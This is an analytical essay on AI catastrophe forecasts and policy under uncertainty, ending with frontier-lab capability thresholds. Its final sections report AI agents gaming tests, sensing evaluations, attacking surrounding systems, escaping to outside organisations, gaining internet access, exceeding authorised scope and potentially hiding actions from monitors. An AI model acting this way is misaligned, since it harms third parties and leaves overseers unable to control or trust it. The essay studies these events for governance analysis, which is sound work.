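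Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published figures are too high, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. With eight billion people alive, a 1 per cent chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths, while a 0.01 per cent chance means 800,000. A hundredfold error in the estimated damage would have changed the best height of a Dutch dike by about a metre and a half, on the Delta Commission's values. A hundredfold error in the probability of extinction could decide whether a government funds some research or tries to stop AI development.

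In October 2026, AI as Normal Technology reissued the essay with a preface saying that the estimates had not become more rigorous. Narayanan and Kapoor stress that they support quantitative forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises FRI's expert panel.

The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz, author of *Prophecy* (2026), raises the related objection that the estimates vary so much because people are clueless. The Irish Times illustrates the spread with a 2023 group of nine forecasters who gave a 30.5 per cent chance that AI would kill most of humanity by 2200. But Véliz also thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth.

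Her stronger point is that the forecasts may frighten people into paralysis, or into handing power to those who promise safety and do not deserve it. She compares technology executives to the bankers of 2008, who gambled mostly with other people's money. Such fear would be dangerous even if the forecasts were accurate. But silence about a real danger also does harm, and she gives no way to compare the two harms.

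### Replies to the sceptics

A government that refuses to estimate a risk still has to decide what to do about it. Telling the Future makes the general point that every decision contains an implicit forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that restricting AI would probably increase existential risk. In a comment on the original essay at AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander asked how they could know that if nobody can estimate the risk.

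Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict freedom. This rule is defensible, but it is a value judgement, and societies do not apply it everywhere. Drug companies, for example, have to show that a medicine is safe enough before they sell it. If AI were regulated the same way, ignorance about it would count against releasing it.

*A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024) argues that probabilities also make forecasters accountable and can complement scenarios. Hickman worked for the forecasting platform Metaculus, so she had an interest in defending forecasts. Her point about accountability is right for questions that will be answered soon, but less so for extinction by 2100.

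Forecasters could also report a range. Suppose someone thinks the risk is equally likely to be 10, 1, 0.1 or 0.01 per cent. The average is 2.8 per cent, although three of the four possibilities are 1 per cent or lower. Bates's *'Dissolving' AI Risk* gives a best estimate of about 1.6 per cent for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, but warns that averages mislead when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. The average is still the right number for a cost-benefit calculation, but the range shows how much a government might gain by finding out which of the four possibilities is true before it does anything expensive.

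Forecasts of smaller harms may help to test forecasters. The Automatic AI Risks Outlook includes disasters small enough to happen and be counted, so its AI forecasters will build up a record. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, doubts that such data can be extended to extinction, because there are too few deaths from AI to establish a trend, and any trend would describe today's systems rather than the future ones people worry about. A record of small harms can therefore discredit a forecaster who gets them badly wrong, but it cannot confirm anyone's estimate of extinction.

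Another reader of AI as Normal Technology objects that a single probability does not show what a policy would achieve, and none of this answers that objection. An estimate of 3 per cent already includes a guess about what governments and companies will do to prevent the disaster. If people expect strong safeguards, their estimate will be lower, and a minister who reads it as a reason to drop the safeguards will be making a serious mistake. Climate scientists avoid this problem by comparing scenarios with and without cuts in emissions. FRI's separate forecasts for slow and rapid progress are a step in that direction, but they don't compare particular policies.

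### Failed prophecies and the evidence of survival

Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* lists many feared catastrophes since the First World War that never happened. In the early 1930s the British politician Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that air power would wipe out European civilisation in the next war, but the Second World War killed about 7 per cent of Europe's people, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War. In 1950 Leo Szilard popularised the idea of cobalt bombs that could make the whole Earth radioactive, but nobody built one. In 1968 the zoologist Paul Ehrlich predicted mass starvation in the 1970s.

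The list is less damning than it looks. It includes *The Limits to Growth*, which projected a collapse that is not yet due. Some dangers also shrank because people acted on the warnings, as when governments phased out the gases that destroy ozone. The failures are mainly evidence against forecasts made with certainty. If ten independent warnings each had a 5 per cent chance of coming true, there would be about a 60 per cent chance that none did. Baldwin was wrong to say that civilisation would be destroyed, but its survival is only weak evidence against an estimate of 5 per cent.

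Humanity's survival is weak evidence that the risk of catastrophe is low, for a similar reason. If the chance of disaster is *p* each year, the chance of getting through *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. People have lived with nuclear weapons for 81 years. If the yearly chance of a civilisation-ending nuclear war had been 1 per cent, the chance of surviving this long would still have been 44 per cent. At 5 per cent a year it would have been under 2 per cent, so survival so far makes very high yearly risks unlikely.

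Extinction is harder to estimate from past records because nobody survives to record it. Imagine 1,000 planets with a 1 per cent yearly risk of extinction and 1,000 with none. After 81 years, about 440 of the risky planets still have inhabitants, whose history contains no extinction, just like that of the inhabitants of the safe planets. One reply is that most of the surviving planets are safe ones, so survival is still some evidence of safety. Philosophers disagree about how to count this evidence. For advanced AI, past survival is even weaker evidence, since the systems people fear did not exist then.

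### Who decides what counts as a catastrophe?

The estimates in the table count deaths, dollars and other harms to people. Many scholars of existential risk use a different definition. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's covers both the extinction of intelligent life from Earth and the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development. His definition is a problem for the given-goals claim, because someone has to decide which futures are desirable.

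In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Cremer and Kemp argue that a small group has made that decision for everybody else. They call its outlook the "techno-utopian approach" and trace it to three beliefs. Transhumanism holds that it would be valuable to develop people into something beyond human. Total utilitarianism holds that we should maximise total well-being, including by creating more happy beings. Strong longtermism gives priority to effects on the very distant future. On this approach, a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress would be an existential catastrophe, and so would extinction in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp doubt that most people would agree. They cite a survey in which only 23.6 per cent of philosophers were consequentialists, a broader group that includes utilitarians.

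Cremer and Kemp call the field elitist, since its researchers are concentrated around Oxford, Cambridge and San Francisco and much of its money comes from billionaires. They also worry that the remedies could do harm. Bostrom, for example, has discussed worldwide surveillance as protection against dangerous inventions, but an authoritarian state could exploit that surveillance. In *Democratising Risk* (2024), a later version of the paper, Cremer and Kemp call this danger "response risk". They want researchers to study the probability of extinction separately from the ethics of what would make a future good, and to let a wider public judge which risks are worth taking.

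One answer is that scholars only give advice. Cremer and Kemp reply that this advice has already influenced, for example, a report by the UN Secretary-General and British government policy. Another answer is the philosopher Toby Ord's proposal that humanity should first make itself safe and then hold a "Long Reflection" on what future it wants. Cremer and Kemp object that nobody can tell whether humanity is safe from losing its potential before deciding what that potential is. This is a good objection to Ord's broad definition of existential catastrophe, but it is much weaker for extinction, which they accept most people would want to avoid. For the same reason, it mostly doesn't apply to FRI's questions about deaths.

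Their complaint that the field prefers research on safe AI to slowing AI down is also out of date. The Irish Times reports that by September 2026 even Elon Musk and Sam Altman were backing calls to slow AI development.

Wider participation might not produce the results that critics or researchers expect. When FRI asked for the probability of an AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, the public's estimate was 35 per cent and the experts' was 62 per cent. Citizens are entitled to decide how much risk they will accept, but they would still need to choose whose estimate to believe.

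## Steering without reliable forecasts

A government that distrusts every published probability of an AI disaster still has to choose a policy. Philosophers, ecologists and policy analysts have developed several ways to choose one without a reliable forecast. Most rely on the claim that managers who cannot foresee their mistakes can still notice and undo them in time.

### Small steps

Because Popper thought nobody can foresee the growth of knowledge, he recommended reforming society one institution at a time. *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) contrasts this "piecemeal" engineering with "utopian" engineering, which rebuilds a whole society from a blueprint. The piecemeal engineer changes one institution, such as unemployment insurance, then compares the result with what he expected and looks for unwanted effects. If he reformed everything together, he could not tell which reform caused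 which result. Tanzania's government moved its farmers so fast that it had little time to learn from the first bad harvests.

"The Science of 'Muddling Through'" (1959), by the American political scientist Charles Lindblom, defended officials for working in small steps. Administrators compare a few options that differ slightly from present policy, so they only have to predict the effects of the differences. The textbook method was to rank their values, list every possible policy, predict all the consequences and pick the best, which nobody can do for a complicated problem.

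Lindblom's administrators don't need an agreed goal either. In his example, liberals and conservatives in Congress both voted to extend old-age insurance, the liberals because they wanted a stronger welfare state and the conservatives because they hoped unions would then demand fewer private pensions. Muddling through therefore weakens both the given-goals claim and the prediction claim.

Lindblom's incrementalism still assumes that present policy is tolerable and that a small change produces a small, informative result. The second assumption fails near a tipping point, as in the fish-stock model, where one more small step caused a collapse that a step back could not undo. His argument also depends on every important interest having an advocate, and he later conceded that business has much more influence than most.

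### Experiments, stress tests and spare capacity

Adaptive management, which the Canadian ecologist C. S. Holling and his colleagues developed in the 1970s, turns policies into planned experiments. In 1996 the managers of Glen Canyon Dam in Arizona released a week-long flood to rebuild the sandbars of the Colorado River. The bars grew, but much of the sand came from other parts of the existing bars. Later managers timed their floods to follow storms that had washed new sand into the river.

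Adaptive management assumes that managers can repeat an experiment and measure the result, and that their superiors will tolerate failure. Carl Walters, one of its founders, reported in 1997 that only seven of the 25 planning exercises he had joined led to large experiments.

Robust decision-making, the method of Lempert and his RAND colleagues, reverses the order of "predict then act". Analysts start with a proposed plan, run it through hundreds or thousands of simulated futures, and look for the combination of conditions that makes it fail. For a water agency in southern California, they found that the existing plan did badly if rainfall dropped sharply, less of it seeped into the groundwater, and climate change also cut imported supplies. The agency could then watch for those conditions and prepare extra supplies. The analysts don't need to assign probabilities at the start, but someone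 must eventually judge whether those conditions are likely enough to be worth paying to avoid.

The method does not assume that the future can be predicted, but it still largely assumes that the system can be modelled, since a computer can only explore futures that its model allows. Ten thousand runs of van Dantzig's flood model would not have revealed the weak soil under the dikes, because the model left it out.

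Polycentric governance spreads decisions over many partly independent authorities, so that a mistake usually stays local and others can copy what works. The exception is a mistake whose effects spread, such as the release of a virus. Elinor Ostrom, the American political economist most associated with the idea, compared police forces around Indianapolis in the 1970s and found that small suburban departments performed as well as the larger city force or better.

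A resilient society concentrates on limiting damage and recovering from it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor favour this approach for AI and adopt the legal scholars Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens's definition of resilience as a system's capacity to deal with harm. It combines action before the harm, such as training hospital staff, with action afterwards. This approach depends least on forecasts, but it assumes that enough will be left to recover.

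### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why correction can come too late. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what harmful effects it will have. Once they know, change has become slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes the later difficulty to the groups that have grown up around the technology and want it to continue.

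Leaded petrol went on sale in the United States in 1923 as a cure for engine knock. The next year, five workers died of lead poisoning at a New Jersey refinery that was making the additive. In 1925 the physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that the poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public noticed. In 1926 a government committee found no good grounds for a ban and asked for more research, and the industry paid for most of it. When American regulators began removing the lead in the 1970s, oil refineries and car engines everywhere already depended on it. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

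The dilemma describes the order of events correctly but overstates both difficulties. Henderson had a good idea of the danger in 1925, although he could not prove it. Late control was also affordable. In 1985 the Environmental Protection Agency estimated that removing most of the remaining lead would bring benefits worth several times the cost. Average lead levels in Americans' blood fell by more than three-quarters between the late 1970s and about 1990. The greatest harm from the delay was the lead poisoning that occurred in the meantime.

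Collingridge's remedy was to prefer technologies that people can correct cheaply. *Collingridge dilemma*, an encyclopaedia article, describes a related approach called "Intelligent Trial and Error", in which decisions stay decentralised, changes stay manageable and designers keep technologies flexible. Genus and Stirling review his work in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, focusing on accountability and public engagement. Leaded petrol shows why both matter, since the companies best placed to learn about the harm early were also selling the product.

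### Strict rules, staged rules and waiting

Suppose a government must regulate a new technology that may turn out to be mild or severe. A strict rule causes losses immediately but prevents nearly all the harm. Waiting causes no losses unless the technology is severe. A staged rule imposes light duties now and tightens them if warning signs appear. The losses below are invented, and *p* is the probability that the technology is severe.

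| Policy | Loss if mild | Loss if severe | Expected loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rule | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Waiting | 0 | 100 | 100*p* | 90 |
| Staged rule | 4 | 30 | 4 + 26*p* | 20 |

Waiting has the lowest expected loss when 100*p* < 4 + 26*p*, which means *p* below about 5 per cent. The strict rule has the lowest when 4 + 26*p* > 10, or *p* above about 23 per cent, and the staged rule is best in between. A government therefore needs only enough evidence to tell which of the three ranges *p* falls in. Even that can be hard to establish, since the FRI panel's estimates for an AI catastrophe, 2 per cent with slow progress and 10 per cent with rapid progress, fall on either side of the 5 per cent boundary.

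Minimax regret is a way of choosing a policy without probabilities. A policy's regret in a given future is its loss minus the loss of the best policy for that future, and this method selects the policy whose largest regret is smallest. In the severe future the lowest available loss is 10, so the regrets are 0 for the strict rule, 90 for waiting and 20 for the staged rule. In the mild future they are 10, 0 and 4. Minimax regret therefore selects the strict rule, whose largest regret is 10.

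But the losses in the table are forecasts too. If the strict rule cost more than 15, the staged rule would be the minimax-regret choice instead. The strict rule's loss of 10 in the severe future also depends on the rule addressing the right danger. If there is a one in five chance that it doesn't, and society pays for the rule but suffers the harm anyway, the average loss in the severe future is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 110 = 30. The strict rule is then no better than the staged one in the severe future and worse in the mild one.

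Early regulation sometimes goes wrong. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) cites the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, an American attempt to regulate home taping that personal computers made mostly obsolete almost immediately. American controls on encryption software did more damage. Officials in the 1990s feared that criminals would hide their messages, so they restricted exports of strong encryption and proposed giving the government a way to access all private communications. As Narayanan and Kapoor recount in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, courts and the executive eventually rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. But rules can become entrenched, just as technologies do. In 2015 security researchers found that attackers could still trick many browsers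 and websites into using the weak encryption that the export rules had encouraged.

The staged rule's loss of 30 also depends on a forecast that the warning signs will come early enough to act on. If the severe harm arrives without warning, its loss is 104.

### Errors that nobody survives

Trial and error works only for those who survive the errors. Airlines could learn from crashes because the rest of the industry kept flying. Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis (2019) holds that if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world first leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. In the semi-anarchic condition, states cannot reliably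 stop small groups from doing what almost everyone condemns, and no authority can reliably stop states from doing the same.

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and a black ball is a technology that destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, but we don't know whether the urn contains one. One of his examples is a hypothetical world where physics lets anyone make a nuclear bomb from simple materials.

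In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology*, Nielsen (2024) defines a "recipe for ruin" as simple, cheap instructions that a small group could follow to do catastrophic damage to humanity. If a million people could follow the recipe, and each had a one in a million chance of doing so in a given year, the chance that somebody would do so that year is 63 per cent. Nielsen, a physicist who used to work on AI, expects people to discover such recipes eventually if present institutions continue. He adds that the danger depends on what else exists when a recipe is discovered, since a pathogen that would ruin one population may do nothing to an immune one. There might be no defence against some recipes, though, and the only protection would be never to discover them.

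Bostrom's remedy for the worst of these cases is the capacity to watch everybody in real time, which in some scenarios must be in place before anyone makes the invention. Helen Toner, who was on the OpenAI board that dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, takes the dangers of AI seriously. But in *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong* (2025), she calls Bostrom's paper probably her least favourite on existential risk. She argues that people who plan for black balls neglect the harm their remedies would do in a world without any. Many dangerous inventions are probably grey, with a risk that depends on how society handles them.

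A government powerful enough to prevent every error could also keep itself in office for ever, and nobody outside it could correct its mistakes. Permanent tyranny is also an error that society cannot undo. Suppose ruinous inventions carry a risk of 0.2 per cent a year, and worldwide surveillance cuts this to 0.05 per cent but brings a 0.2 per cent yearly chance of permanent tyranny. Over a century, the chance of one disaster or the other rises from 18 to 22 per cent. If the yearly chance of tyranny were only 0.1 per cent, the total would fall to 14 per cent. Nobody knows either risk, so the danger of tyranny does not refute Bostrom's argument. Toner admits that humanity is probably doomed if true black balls exist.

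The choice is less stark for hazards with a bottleneck. Nuclear inspectors can watch uranium enrichment rather than everybody, because a bomb needs material that is very hard to make. Still, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that enforcement has taken decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. They think AI has no equivalent bottleneck, since the main techniques are widely known and rivals can match the leading models within months.

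### Proposals for AI

Winter and Bullock assume that transformative AI may arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what it will do or how best to govern it, that its military uses will make some government oversight necessary, and that suitable institutions take years to build. They conclude that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now and spend almost without limit on building the capacity to regulate well, a strategy they call "radical optionality".

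Most of their measures are cheap for the companies. The Biden administration proposed a reporting rule that would have required about five firms to send an email every few months. Winter and Bullock also want protection for whistleblowers, better security against the theft of models, more government testing and much better pay for experts. They prefer rules that an agency can update. Fixed thresholds can become outdated quickly. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after a final training run that apparently cost under $6 million.

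In the decision table, suppose such preparation halves the staged rule's loss in the severe future, from 30 to 15, but adds 1 to its loss in either future. The staged rule then loses 16 in the severe future and 5 in the other. Its largest regret is 6, which makes it preferable to the strict rule under minimax regret. It also has the lowest expected loss for any probability of the severe future from about 6 to 45 per cent. Better preparation therefore matters most to a government that cannot estimate the probability, which supports Winter and Bullock's main point.

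Their argument for almost unlimited spending is weaker. They write that even a 5 per cent chance of some benefit would justify the cost a thousand times over. This is an expected-value calculation with an invented probability, the kind of reasoning that critics of extinction forecasts reject. Expert staff are also scarcer than money, as they acknowledge by calling recruitment the most important factor.

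They concede that officials with new powers may look for reasons to use them, so they left wider emergency powers off their list. They cite the American government's dispute with Anthropic, in which officials appeared to use powers meant for foreign adversaries to punish a domestic company for its position in a contract negotiation. They also suggest that governments should be allowed to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders.

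Narayanan and Kapoor recommend similar measures, though their view of AI is nearly the opposite. They expect it to spread slowly, like earlier technologies, and think restricting access to dangerous models would gain at most a few months. They would rather screen orders for synthetic DNA and pay people to find security flaws in hospitals and power grids. Software that finds flaws far faster than people can has been freely available for years, and defenders have benefited from it because they know their own systems best. They admit that the early years of the internet did not go smoothly, since 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites and search engines.

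Most of their proposals, such as transparency rules and early-warning systems, would help whatever AI turns out to be like. By their own account, the exceptions are open release of powerful models and competition among regulators, which should help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend pursuing these measures cautiously and being ready to change course, which is hard to reconcile with open release because nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have copied it. They also acknowledge that resilience needs new laws, funding and cooperation among many agencies, which the American government is bad at. Resilience depends less on accurate forecasts than restrictions on AI companies do, but more on capable administration.

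Toner takes her terms from Virginia Postrel's 1998 book *The Future and Its Enemies*, which contrasts "dynamism", meaning constant experiment and competition, with "stasis", which values stability and control. She sees stasis in several things AI safety advocates have done, such as assuming that fewer leading AI projects would be safer and briefly campaigning in 2023 for licences to train advanced models. But she thinks advanced AI threatens dynamism too, because a few people could use it to hold on to power, AI systems could take control themselves, or people could gradually give up the ability to direct their own future. A policy that prevented these outcomes by concentrating power would fail by her standard. She says she has no real solutions, though she favours transparency, outside audits, and open models, with some caution before the most advanced releases.

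Even audits are contentious. Winter and Bullock support licensed private verifiers in principle, but Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, objects that AI companies would pay the verifiers who judge them, as banks paid the agencies that rated their securities before 2008. He would instead control access to particular dangerous abilities, perhaps with identity checks like those banks run on new customers. This approach is more precise, but it assumes that someone can tell in advance which abilities are dangerous.

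Campaigners must also consider how others will react to their plans. *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (Ngo, 2024) argues that the AI safety movement tends to seek power, by raising money, placing people in government and keeping research secret, even where its motives are good. Outsiders cannot check those motives, so they judge a proposal by who would gain power from it, and resist it. Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, thinks campaigners who feel responsible for guaranteeing a good outcome will try to control others, provoke a backlash and then seek still more control. He recommends informing the public, building safeguards against concentrated power, and supporting competent decision-makers even if they are not yet worried about AI. The Californian bill offers some support for his account. Narayanan and Kapoor report that its opponents included both companies with a commercial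 interest and scholars who thought the government was exceeding its legitimate authority.

A later reader dismissed Ngo's post as irrelevant because any prominent issue in America will now divide the parties, however cooperative its campaigners are. That may be right, but polarisation strengthens the case for caution about new powers, because the party that creates them will not always be the one using them.

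## Frontier AI: rules tied to measured capabilities

People who disagree about the chance of an AI catastrophe can still agree on what to do if a particular model turns out to be dangerous. Frontier AI companies, and more recently some governments, have written rules based on this principle. Most of them use capability thresholds, which are measured levels of AI ability at which a developer or a law requires specified safeguards.

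### How a threshold works

The method has four steps:

1. Name an ability that could cause severe harm, such as helping an amateur to make a biological weapon.
2. Design tests that any model with that ability should pass.
3. Decide in advance which safeguards a model that passes will need.
4. Test each new model, and hold back its release or further training until the safeguards are ready.

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks. Anthropic called its sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels. Level 3 was for models that could help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons. It required software that blocks dangerous questions and answers, and stronger protection against theft of the model's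 weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. Anthropic first applied Level 3 in May 2025.

Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI rates its models by how much harm they could do. It must not release a model rated High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model rated Critical needs such safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

The designers of these frameworks wanted to replace forecasting with measurement. A company only has to notice when a model becomes able to help a terrorist, without predicting when that will happen or how likely a disaster is. The approach still depends on the tests capturing the ability, which is the representation claim, and on the developer acting when a model crosses the threshold, which is the steering claim.

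A modest forecast is also still necessary, because testing a model and building safeguards take time. If ability doubles every *d* months and the work takes *t* months, the company has to start when the model reaches a fraction

$$2^{-t/d}$$

of the dangerous level. Suppose the work takes six months. A company that expects ability to double every seven months, as METR first estimated for the length of tasks that models can complete, would start at 55 per cent of the dangerous level. If ability really doubles every four months, models reach the dangerous level after 3.4 months, and the safeguards arrive 2.6 months late.

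### Do the tests capture the ability?

Biology tests were the first to stop providing evidence of safety. Anthropic (2026) explains that its models now pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer use them to argue that a model is safe. But passing does not show that a model is dangerous either. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous, and dangerous models always pass. If only one harmless model in ten can pass, a pass raises the chance of danger to 53 per cent. Once nine in ten can pass, a pass raises it to only 11 per cent.

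Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards anyway, which was a sensible precaution, but it admits that its uncertainty gave it a weak case for persuading other companies and governments to act.

Hacking is easier to test than biology because testers can let a model carry out the dangerous act itself on a computer they control, whereas nobody can ethically let an amateur finish a biological weapon. The representation claim is therefore much stronger for hacking. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's model Astra scored 100 per cent on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra's training data might have contained the answers, so it built a second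 test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Experts also set Astra to work on a well-protected browser and operating system, where it found previously unknown flaws and built working attacks on them.

Cheating makes a model's test scores harder to interpret. Suppose a model solves 45 of 100 tasks honestly, gets 15 more right by exploiting a fault in the test, and fails 40. Its success rate is 45 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 60 per cent if it counts as success, and 53 per cent if the testers drop those 15 tasks. The model would cross a 50 per cent threshold under the last two conventions but not the first. METR had this problem in June 2026 with OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, and said its own figures were not robust. None of the three conventions is plainly correct, since an agent that can get round a test may also be able to get round a safeguard.

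Models can also recognise when they are being tested. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of this in about 13 per cent of the conversations in an automated safety audit. 24.kg's *OpenAI призывает принять единый стандарт безопасности в сфере ИИ* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects models to become more aware that they are being evaluated. This awareness matters little when a model passes a test of ability, because it cannot fake a skill it lacks. It matters more when the model fails, because the failure might be deliberate, and it matters most in tests of behaviour.

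OpenAI's tests of Astra's behaviour show why a good result can be hard to interpret. The company gave models very hard or impossible tasks, along with a tempting chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 per cent of the tests and Astra in none. Astra may have been better trained, as OpenAI believes, and it also solved some of the tasks legitimately. But a model that held back because it recognised the test would have got the same result.

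### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic had described its policy as a public commitment not to train or release models that could cause catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it replaced the policy with a version that no longer implied it would pause. The company now promises only to keep its existing protections and take a few other measures, whatever its competitors do, and it presents the stronger safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry.

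The company gave several reasons. If it stopped, its competitors would not, and less careful companies might take the lead. Some of the safeguards it would eventually need were beyond any single company. RAND, for example, had judged it "currently not possible" to protect model weights against the most capable state hackers. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. This is a form of Goodhart's law in which the company being measured also decides the result.

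Williams and Freund point out that the promise was never as firm as it sounded, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent ones. They think Anthropic could have paused, used the footnote, or openly dropped the promise, and they prefer the last option. But they accept that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that a real pause would have been a credible warning to everyone else.

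Anthropic also changed the substance of the policy by raising its next threshold for AI that does AI research. The old threshold was a model able to do all the work of a junior remote researcher at Anthropic. The new one is a model that could compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018–2024, into one, which had previously been the test for the threshold after that. A company that can raise a threshold as its models approach it has not really committed itself in advance. By July 2026 Anthropic had revised the policy four more times, according to the list in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

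Anthropic had good reasons to change a rule that no competitor followed, and its existing safeguards stayed in place. But the claim that rules tied to measured capabilities can steer AI development still failed for the most important rule, because the company withdrew its promise to pause before having to keep it.

### OpenAI's first Critical model

OpenAI's threshold did lead to action. On 7 August 2026 the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra, still in development, had reached the Critical level for cyber attacks. A model can reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. OpenAI added monitoring of Astra's tool use, then confirmed the rating on 1 September. The published evidence concerned a browser and an operating system, while the definition refers to "many" systems, so OpenAI had to use its judgement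 and chose the more cautious rating.

OpenAI restricted Astra's most advanced hacking skills to a small group of testers and planned to give more defenders access later. It also trained the model to refuse more requests. In tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of prompts designed to get round its rules, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in eight tries. Real attempts are not independent, but refusals alone would not stop a patient attacker. OpenAI has other defences, including software that detects misuse and bans for abusive accounts.

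Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned the safeguards might also interrupt ordinary users' legitimate work, even work unrelated to security. OpenAI accepted this risk, which supports the steering claim. The company also judged for itself that the safeguards were good enough for release.

### Incidents and pauses

The thresholds gave less warning of what happened inside the companies. In July 2026 OpenAI agents taking a hacking test reached systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. Later that month Anthropic disclosed that its own models had reached three outside organisations during faulty tests. In August it halted outside cyber evaluations and paused some training for several weeks. In September a research model at OpenAI gained limited access to the internet during training. OpenAI has since told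 more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

The main decisions to hold something back had different triggers:

| 2026 | Decision | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI reveals a two-week pause in training models for release, and holds its largest run until 28 August | The Hugging Face incident and early evidence about Astra |
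| 1 September | OpenAI restricts Astra's hacking skills | Tests and expert assessment |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI halts training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model's access to the internet |
| September | OpenAI shelves the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |
| November to January | Anthropic delays training its next model by at least six weeks | A higher standard that it set itself |

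On a favourable reading, OpenAI managed the risk well. It gave up time despite close competition, and its new monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing as the activity it monitors, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Before OpenAI restarted training in October, teams of its agents tried to break out of their restricted environments, and engineers fixed the flaws the agents found. OpenAI also became faster at responding. Under the August rules, an alert could take 30 minutes, and staff then had another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they were expected to stop the activity. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that by November OpenAI could stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to do so.

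The less favourable reading is that control came after the event, and the strongest evidence for it is in OpenAI's own account. Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face incident, and OpenAI had rated no earlier model Critical. Its rule requiring safeguards during development therefore did not apply to the agents that got out, even though they were capable enough to do damage. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. It had not monitored every test and training run that used tools, because it had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest.

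Outside checks were also incomplete. In October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

The second reading fits the evidence on containment inside the company better, because the incidents led to the largest changes and involved models below the threshold that was supposed to trigger protection. The favourable reading fits the evidence on release better, since testing led OpenAI to restrict Astra and shelve its successor. Much of this resembles how airlines learned from crashes and near misses, which works as long as the early failures are survivable.

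Anthropic's delay is harder to judge because no incident or test result explains it. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the new one. It does accept that Anthropic moved something, because the company's share prospectus had already mentioned the delay and a false statement there would carry legal risk. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that smaller research runs continued, which will make up for some of the lost time. The delay was probably real, but outsiders cannot tell how much it slowed the company.

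### Public rules and the evidence dilemma

Governments could require what companies now do voluntarily, but they have to decide when. The International AI Safety Report 2026, by an international group of experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma" much like Collingridge's. AI changes quickly and evidence about its risks appears slowly, so early rules may prove useless or harmful and later ones may not arrive in time. AI as Normal Technology accepts that evidence of an existential risk may come too late, but adds that governments have to set priorities and give little attention to some risks, such as alien invasion.

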